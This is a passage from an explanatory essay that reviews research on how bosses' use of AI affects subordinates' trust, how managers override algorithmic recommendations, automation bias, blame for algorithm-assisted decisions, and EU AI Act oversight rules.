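Schilke and Reimann choose one concrete concern for each of Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy. For cognitive legitimacy, it is typicality, meaning whether people normally do such work this way. For pragmatic legitimacy, it is commitment, meaning whether the person is dedicated to the job and takes responsibility for it. For moral legitimacy, it is authenticity, meaning whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgement.

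They expect people to notice almost at once that using AI is not the usual way to do a job. This prompts people to think harder about whether the person using it is still making an effort and being sincere, and if they decide not, they trust that person less. If AI use seems ordinary, people may never consider these questions.

Schilke and Reimann considered competence for pragmatic legitimacy but left it out of their account because AI help is ambiguous. It can make someone look more capable or too dependent, and observers can't tell whether to credit the person or the tool. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it omits subordinates' belief in their leader's competence, which a better machine damages most directly.

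They first looked at how people put such concerns into words. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who says she has started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and each wrote answers to three questions, one for each kind of legitimacy. ChatGPT then scored every answer from 1 to 10 for each of the three concerns, using lists of related words, and the researchers checked the results. The average scores were:

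| What the question asked about | Typicality | Commitment | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether this is accepted, common practice | 5.63 | 3.36 | 3.01 |
| Whether she is useful and doing her job properly | 2.28 | 6.80 | 2.30 |
| Whether this is right and sincere | 2.13 | 3.33 | 7.89 |

Each concern scored highest on the question meant to bring it out, but the questions largely suggested the answers. After reading that moral legitimacy is about doing what is right and sincere, people wrote about sincerity. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the prompts made the answers somewhat less spontaneous. They also left out the 54 people who had no concerns, so the results show what critics of AI use object to, but not how many people would object.

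The comments are more useful. Some people thought the manager was taking the easy route or not paying attention to the candidates, and one complained that she was "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology". The last complaint would be harder to make about a tool with a proven record.

In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading icon. Average trust in him was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15 per cent, or just under half a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.8 points. But the measured fall is close to what Ober reports for other occupations, and a replication with the same design found the same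 pattern.

Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann estimated separately how much of the fall in trust could be explained by each rating. The estimates were 0.63 points for commitment, 0.52 for authenticity and 0.37 for typicality, compared with a total fall of 0.43. If these estimates are right, a director who used ChatGPT but still seemed just as committed would have lost little or no trust.

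Typicality had almost no link with trust once the analysis included the other two ratings. Schilke and Reimann take this to mean that typicality affects trust through those ratings, as they had predicted. But the experiment randomised only the disclosure, so it cannot establish the order of these effects. Someone who disliked the director's letter might have rated him lower on everything. They acknowledge that proving the sequence would need experiments that change how typical the behaviour seems without changing anything else.

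This experiment comes closer to testing a boss's legitimacy than most of the earlier ones, because participants played his subordinates. But nobody asked them whether he had the right to dismiss people. A warehouse worker could think it disgraceful to sack a colleague with a ChatGPT letter and still accept that the director has the right to sack people. The participants also had no earlier experience of him, and they judged him on a dismissal, which is about the worst message a boss can send.

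### Messages the boss didn't write

Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida surveyed 1,158 full-time American professionals about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, describes the eight versions of the scenario. The sender was either the participant or the participant's supervisor, and AI's contribution ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt. Only some participants saw that prompt.

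The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83 per cent thought the supervisor sincere when AI had helped only lightly with a message, compared with between 40 and 52 per cent when it had helped heavily. The share who found the message professional fell from 95 per cent to between 69 and 73 per cent. The largest drop was in the share who agreed that the supervisor was the author. Dolan reports that 93 per cent agreed when the message was lightly edited, but only 25 per cent did when AI had done most of the writing and the prompt was hidden.

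People did not think the heavily assisted messages were less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way. But the supervisor's attitude bothered them, and some called it lazy or dishonest. One respondent quoted in HR Dive, a trade publication, said that when a boss praises the team and then asks for more, not bothering to write the message makes all of it feel disingenuous. Others expected a manager to be able to write a simple email unaided, and thought that using AI for it might show a lack of leadership or communication skills.

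Participants judged the same amount of AI help more favorably when they imagined using it themselves. Cardon's explanation in USC Marshall's *Quoted* is that people assume they check their own drafts and make sure the email sounds like them, but don't assume their boss does the same. He thinks employees tolerate AI in routine messages but judge it more harshly in those that require "emotional labor", such as performance reviews or sympathy notes.

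The University of Florida also says the findings show that employees can often detect AI-written text. The survey is poor evidence for that, because the researchers told participants how much AI had contributed. Commercial polls on managers and AI are even weaker evidence. HR Dive cites one by the careers site Resume Builder, in which nearly all managers who used AI at work said they used it for decisions on raises, promotions, layoffs and dismissals, and most were confident that it was fair. Such polls bring their sponsors publicity, and managers' confidence in the tool doesn't show what their staff think of them.

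Leaders seem to expect this reaction. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, published online in July 2026) reports four studies with 2,507 participants, which found leaders reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees on their behalf. The first study asked 206 American managers about collecting feedback from their subordinates. Leaders worried mainly that they could no longer show that they cared and, less consistently, that they would lose control of the conversation. A comparison with a human assistant showed that the reluctance was specific to AI, and it was strongest for sensitive subjects. An assistant that holds the conversation does more than ChatGPT drafting an email, so this reluctance may not extend to drafting.

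### Does the penalty fade?

If people trust AI users less because AI use is unusual, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann make this point, and suggest that companies could reduce the loss by presenting AI use as a standard part of the job. But in their earlier experiments, Reimann told Ober, trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often, and a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. The age pattern among patients is consistent with this, since adults under 45 lowered their ratings of doctors who used AI by more than older adults did.

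Microsoft's engineers provide a better test, because nearly all of them use AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of them each reviewed four pieces of code in autumn 2025. Each piece came with a short note on whether its author had used AI and whether the author was Level 1, a junior grade, or Principal, a very senior one. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so the same code appeared with different labels.

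The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author's competence or laziness. The estimated drop in competence ratings was 0.07 standard deviations, within the margin of error. Of these engineers, 97.8 per cent used AI to write code at least occasionally, and 81 per cent used it to review code.

Butler and colleagues compare their result to an earlier one by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41 per cent of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9 per cent less competent. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and 0.02 among those who had.

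The Microsoft result has several limits. The researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label, and a label that went unnoticed could not have caused a penalty. Some engineers clearly had noticed it, since in a set of written comments, 12 per cent of those on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, against 3 per cent of those on the rest. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually comfortable with them. Butler and colleagues measured neither trust nor how typical AI use seemed, so they could not test whether typicality explains why there was no penalty.

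The engineers' results and Reimann's remark can both be true if AI becomes normal one task at a time. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still find it odd for a director to use it when dismissing people. On that view, the penalty should disappear first for code, forecasts and meeting notes, and last for praise, condolences and dismissals. Nobody has tested this by following the same workplace over several years.

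The rank label, unlike the AI label, did change ratings. Junior and senior engineers alike rated identical code better, and its author more competent, when they were told a Principal engineer had written it. Disclosing AI use did not detectably reduce this advantage. This is status generalisation, the tendency to treat rank as a sign of ability, which Milanovich and colleagues suspected in cockpits. It could protect a leader's standing for some time after a machine has surpassed her. However, a Principal engineer is not necessarily the reviewer's boss, and the reviewers knew nothing else about the author.

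*Inspired or entitled?*, a study of coworkers, argues that as AI becomes standard, knowing who uses it reveals less about a person, and that people also react to what a colleague achieves with AI. How they react depends on how closely their own tasks are tied to that colleague's.

### Seeming lazy and being outperformed

A manager who seems lazy or insincere can counter that impression by writing the congratulations herself or showing staff what she changed in the draft. Schilke and Reimann similarly advise people to signal effort and to show that a human stands behind the work. None of this helps a leader who makes worse decisions than the machine. If the supermarket supervisor spends two hours on a roster when the scheduling system would have produced a better one in seconds, her staff may admire her dedication and still wonder why they have to work to her plan.

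The disclosure experiments provide little evidence on this problem because their tasks, such as writing a dismissal notice or a congratulatory email, have no correct answer that the AI could reach more often than the boss.

Meanwhile, AI has begun to beat experts at a kind of judgement that organisations promote people for. Research groups rely on their senior members to know which experiments are worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A human expert or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

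They compared how much computing it took to reach the same result. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. A model attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

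Senior researchers also choose which problems to work on, but Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem, so they did not test who is better at this. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation, while a leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. In four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, since real research seldom comes with one. Without it, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with only four problems this could be chance.

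A team could therefore watch a model design better experiments than the head of the laboratory and still need the head to choose the question and recognise a fluke. The team would also struggle to show that a machine chooses questions better than the head does, because experts disagree about which research is better. Anthropic has built a benchmark from experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Although the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree, Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only 77 per cent of the time.

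Nobody seems to have studied a leader who openly uses a tool that her subordinates know to be better than she is. Gordon came close, but varied whether leaders explained their decisions rather than how accurate the AI was. The indirect evidence is mixed. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people in the thirteen experiments who were confident in AI's accuracy lost less trust, which suggests that leaders would lose less trust by using a proven tool. But students in Pezzo and Pezzo's study gave a doctor less credit for a correct diagnosis that came from a proven aid.

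A leader could gain her staff's trust and still be rated less competent. Once everyone knows that the tool is better, staff should see using it as conscientious rather than lazy, and ignoring it as careless. But they would still credit the tool for good decisions, and her rated competence would fall. A study that asked only about trust would miss that fall.

The nearest existing experiment is on academic advising, where an AI assistant supported a human adviser. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* reports that when the adviser made errors, participants rated her expertise, integrity and benevolence lower and felt less comfortable with her. How the AI operated made no detectable difference to their trust in her, and a further statistical test moderately favoured there being no effect. Her errors did not significantly change their opinion of the AI. If bosses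 are like advisers in this respect, the supermarket supervisor would lose little trust by announcing that she uses the forecast, and more when everyone can see that she got the numbers wrong.

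## What happens to obedience and to oversight

How often a leader looks wrong to her staff depends partly on which decisions they notice. Suppose the supermarket supervisor has one spare worker each evening and must choose between the tills and the shelves. The next day's figures show which choice was right. Over 100 evenings the scheduling system picks the right option on 90, and the supervisor, deciding alone, picks it on 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong on an evening when the system is wrong. The 100 evenings then divide like this:

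| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 72 | 8 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The two disagree on 26 evenings, and she is right on 8 of those. On the other 74 evenings their choices match, so staff have no reason to compare them. Staff who notice only the disagreements would therefore think the supervisor is right 31 per cent of the time, when she is right 80 per cent of the time overall.

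She can avoid this by adopting the system's choice every evening, which gives her a score of 90. She can do better by overriding it only when she has good reason to. If she overrides it on 7 evenings and is right on 5 of them, her score is 90 + 5 − 2 = 93. With only two options, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so her overrides raise her score overall if more than half of them are right. She can't score above 98, because on 2 evenings she and the system are both wrong.

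The seven overrides help the shop but put her in an awkward position, because the staff-room screen shows that two of those shifts would have gone better without her override. The gain of three evenings in a hundred is too small for anyone to notice, and a supervisor whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would still get at least five of the seven right about 23 per cent of the time. After three months, staff can't tell whether her judgement is good or she was lucky. But if she never overrides, they may reasonably ask what she contributes.

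It is also generous to assume independent errors, because a supervisor and a system that both rely on last year's sales will tend to make the same mistakes. If she is wrong on 6 of the system's 10 bad evenings instead of 2, they disagree on 18 evenings and she is right on only 4 of them, or 22 per cent. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that the plan is right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a mistake called correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information even though both draw on the same evidence. A supervisor who makes this mistake will be too confident whenever the system agrees with her.

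She also has fewer chances to override the system usefully as it improves. If it were right on 99 evenings out of 100 and she were still right on 80, they would disagree on about 21, and she would be right on fewer than one of those.

### What managers do with the right to override

Companies usually let managers override software because it can make mistakes that any person would catch. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a textbook that reached a price of $23 million because an algorithm was tracking competitors' prices. How often people override software varies widely. Clinicians override between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, according to a systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports an experiment in which judges followed a pre-trial risk score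 70 per cent of the time. These rates don't show whether the overrides were right, since dismissing an irrelevant alert counts the same as dismissing a warning about a dangerous drug combination.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines fifteen companies that had adopted a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Software rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and the companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one from the same pool went unhired. On average, the 445 recruiters made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

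The companies' main problem was turnover, since the median worker left after 99 days. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. Among applicants whom a recruiter passed over but hired in a later month, greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds first chosen over them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows chosen over them, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Recruiters did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, because in the six companies with output data, exceptions did not go with higher output per hour.

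Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test lacks. The data show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

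A field experiment at a car-parts retailer gives stronger causal evidence. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides of the company's data-driven tool cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products, for which the tool presumably had years of sales data.

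*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices, and managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can replace them with their own discounts. The managers know about trends that have not yet appeared in the sales data, but they always propose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a price for each.

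The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, all with proposed discounts that the company had forecast would do badly. Blocking those discounts raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. Overrides forecast to do well had been increasing profit. The researchers therefore recommend blocking the overrides that look poor and allowing the rest. In the supermarket example, a filter that stopped the supervisor's two bad overrides and allowed her five good ones would raise the score from 93 to 95. She could then override only when another algorithm approved, and whoever set up that algorithm would have gained the authority she lost.

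Work on shop scheduling comes closest to her situation. The first chapter of Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how store managers can raise labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at another large retailer, where managers improved on the forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. They made the forecasts worse when they were responding to pressure from other people or to badly designed incentives.

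A supervisor feels that kind of pressure from her subordinates, because she deals face to face with the staff who want an easier evening. Overriding the AI's roster to please them may win their trust, as public interventions did among the delivery riders Li and Bitterly studied, but it may also make the roster worse.

Managers may also override AI systems at the wrong moments. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that stock planners make larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after equally poor ones from a conventional model. A supervisor who reacts this way will override the system soon after a conspicuous failure, whether or not she has information the system lacks.

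Some people are better than others at overriding an algorithm. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of only 62 judges in which a subset outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered from information the algorithm lacked. If the same is true of supervisors, a company could give the right to override only to those who use it well, but it would need a record of each person's overrides to find out who they are.

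### When leaders accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias would lead the supermarket's supervisor to follow the system even on the five evenings when the supervisor was right to disagree. An obvious remedy is to have the system show the reasons for each recommendation, so that people can tell when those reasons are bad.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of them also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that it was right only half the time. Over the twelve rounds, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the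 AI's right one 0.6 times.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposite effects on how often people switched to its wrong advice. Other things being equal, people who felt they understood the AI's reasoning switched less often. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs switched more often. In the researchers' statistical model, the first effect was −0.255 and the combined effect of the two beliefs was 0.428, for a net increase of 0.173 in switches to wrong advice.

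The experiment doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse overall. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, not who felt they understood the AI. Among the 200 participants, the correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which could easily be chance. The AI was right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin toss, so any reliance on it was misplaced. Relying more on a system that is right 90 per cent of the time would usually help. Still, the finding that an explanation can persuade people without helping them to judge is worth taking seriously.

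A Russian experiment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. Participants responded to moral dilemmas after hearing answers that went against common moral views. One group heard the answers from six people on a video call who were working for the researchers. Two groups heard them from what they believed was an AI, one with a sentence or two of philosophical reasoning and one without. The AI that gave reasons swayed people almost as much as the unanimous group, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. If a leader passes the AI's explanation on to her team, people who would otherwise have noticed a mistake may stay quiet.

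### Speaking up and working around the system

Subordinates can check both the leader and the system. The supervisor and the system agree on 74 evenings and are wrong on two of them. On those two evenings, only somebody else can catch the error, such as a cashier who knows that a football match has moved to that night. The cashier needs specific knowledge like this, because a vague feeling that the supervisor and the system are both wrong will nearly always be mistaken.

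People may find it easier to object to a machine than to a person. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues report three experiments with 837 participants recruited through a Chinese research platform. Each participant imagined having a leader, either a person or an algorithm called Leaoid, who controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay. In the scenario, the leader asked for opinions and the participant saw a flaw in one of the leader's plans or procedures. Participants rated how willing they would be to point out the flaw, from 1 to 9.

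In the first experiment, willingness averaged 7.13 for the algorithm and 6.70 for the human. In the second, the gap was wide for an unfair division of work (7.15 against 6.26) but not significant for a quarrel within the team. In the third, participants thought the algorithm fairer and felt safer speaking to it, and the feeling of safety seemed to account for the difference in willingness. The researchers' explanation is that a human boss may resent a suggestion or suspect the motive behind it, while an algorithm cannot lose face.

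The descriptions of the leaders may have favored the algorithm. In the first experiment, Leaoid was described as highly able in reasoning and conversation, while the human was described only as having three years' experience. Both kinds of leader also invited comments, which many real leaders don't. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which AI leaders made employees feel less safe, and suggest that people in those studies were mostly receiving orders. In their own experiments, participants only reported what they would do.

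None of the experiments included a human leader who uses an AI, so any conclusion about decision support is an inference. A cashier might find it easier to tell a supervisor "I think the system has missed something" than "I think you are wrong", and the supervisor could agree without embarrassment. But if the supervisor answers every objection by citing the system's record, the cashier has to contradict both the supervisor and the system. Much probably depends on whether the supervisor presents the recommendation as open to question.

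Staff who can't change a decision by objecting may find another way to change it. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of loan officers whose main task had become entering applicants' details into an AI and passing on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the details to get the results they wanted. They appeared to comply with every decision, much as the Polish warehouse managers appeared to accept forecasts they were privately correcting. Such workarounds can help a deserving applicant, but they also corrupt the data the system depends on and hide the disagreement from anyone who might learn from it.

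Faas and colleagues' own experiment suggests a reason for this. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen listed six possible actions, and for some participants the AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. People left with a single option made better decisions than people with a choice, because the AI never removed the right one. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and this grew worse during the session. Among those who did have a choice, people who felt more autonomous also decided better, although confidence could explain both. A company that removed its supervisors' discretion would get the improvement only if its system were as reliable as this one, and would probably also demoralise some of them.

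The evidence on plain obedience is more limited because the experiments on unethical instructions compared human supervisors with AI supervisors and did not include human supervisors advised by AI.

### Who gets the blame

Legal scholars have worried that machine advice will discourage people from using their own judgement. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, the file shows that the judge was warned. A judge who follows the score can point to it if the decision is questioned, so on this account it is always safer to follow the score.

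In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In their first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while drunk. The judge had decided alone, or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Compared with a judge who decided alone, respondents put more blame on one who followed the algorithm, by 9 per cent of the scale, and on one who rejected it, by 6 per cent. The difference between following and rejecting was not significant, and advice from a human had much the same effect. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge.

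These effects were small, and they were not statistically significant in a repeat of the study with 1,423 people. In that second study, when the judge had rejected the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than people with the least. When the judge had followed it, the people who blamed more tended to think that the judge should have relied on personal judgement. "They hold the office," one respondent wrote. A supervisor could therefore face complaints about the same roster both from staff who trust the system and from staff who think she is there to decide.

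Ozer and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier experiment in which students blamed a doctor more for defying a diagnostic aid than for following it. Their samples were much larger and represented the American public, so they are a better guide to public opinion. But participants in both studies didn't work for the person they were judging and hadn't seen how that person's earlier decisions turned out.

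Decision makers may act on a fear of blame even if that fear is misplaced. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things went wrong. If Ozer and colleagues are right, those judges gave up some discretion without getting the protection from blame that they expected.

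The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers. The term fits the bankers who had to defend loan refusals they couldn't change. It fits the supermarket supervisor less well because she can override the roster, but it would fit her better if head office discouraged overrides and still held her accountable for long queues.

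Leaders sometimes shift blame to the algorithm. *How Leaders' Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* (Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga, 2025) builds on earlier findings that people who follow an algorithm claim more responsibility for good outcomes and shift responsibility to the algorithm for bad ones. Staff who watched their supervisor do this would have good reason to doubt her integrity. Her claim to authority rests partly on answering for the results of her decisions, and she weakens it each time she says that the system chose the roster.

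### Rules and records that keep oversight real

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Each system's design must allow those people to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

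High-risk systems include software used to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A program that only predicts how many staff a shop needs at the tills would probably not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts military systems, so it doesn't protect the commanders and staff officers who use Maven. Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to workplace systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

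A formal right to override an algorithm may achieve little, as Poland's public employment service shows. The trade publication People Managing People describes the case in *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, drawing on a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined what help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no guidance on when an override was justified. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because each one attracted attention from their superiors.

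The article suggests that a company count how often people have overruled the AI in the past six months, and worry if they never have. It also mentions VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time, which could mean that the system is good or that officers have stopped thinking. A count can't show which is true. In the supermarket example, the supervisor who scores 93 agrees with the system on 93 evenings out of 100, and so does one who overrides it on seven evenings picked at random.

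A useful log would therefore have to record how each disagreement turned out and what the leader would have chosen before she saw the recommendation. Without her first choice, nobody can tell whether she followed the system because she agreed with it or because she had given up. An enterprise architect quoted in the article says that companies usually record the final outcome but don't always record the disagreement. Staff who notice only the disagreements get a distorted impression, and showing them the whole log would also correct that, since they would see the 72 evenings on which she and the system were both right.

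*Learning from Disagreement* goes further and argues that medical AI should learn from overrides, because each one shows what an expert preferred for a particular patient. But a system trained on the exceptions made by Hoffman and colleagues' recruiters would have learned their mistakes, so the proposal makes more sense if the system learns only from overrides that turned out well. That would help the shop but be less good for the supervisor, because once the system took football matches into account, the shop would no longer need her to remember them.

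The filter on overrides has the best evidence of these measures, because Zalando tested it on real sales. Faas and colleagues tested the removal of options, but only in a simulation with a perfect AI. The evidence is mixed on having people decide before they see the machine's answer. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiment, this practice narrowed the gap in patients' trust between two kinds of medical AI. But Matschak and colleagues' participants also had a first answer of their own, and nearly half of them still abandoned a correct one at least once. The two experiments measured different things, and neither tested the practice on leaders whose subordinates were watching.

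Matschak and colleagues also propose safeguards they did not test, such as reminding users on screen that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to explain why they changed their minds to agree with the AI. Employers more often ask for reasons when someone departs from the recommendation, and the recruiting director felt obliged to defend such choices. This makes it easier to agree with the AI even when it is wrong. A company could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of decisions, including those where the leader followed the system.

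Giving reasons probably helps a leader's standing, since leaders who explained their decisions in Gordon's experiment earned far more trust. It may or may not improve her judgement. A supervisor who has to write down a reason for overriding the AI, such as "road closed, fewer customers expected", may drop a bad override when she has no reason to give. She may also drop a good one to save herself the trouble. A company could test this by requiring reasons in some shops and not in others, then comparing how many overrides managers made and how many were right.
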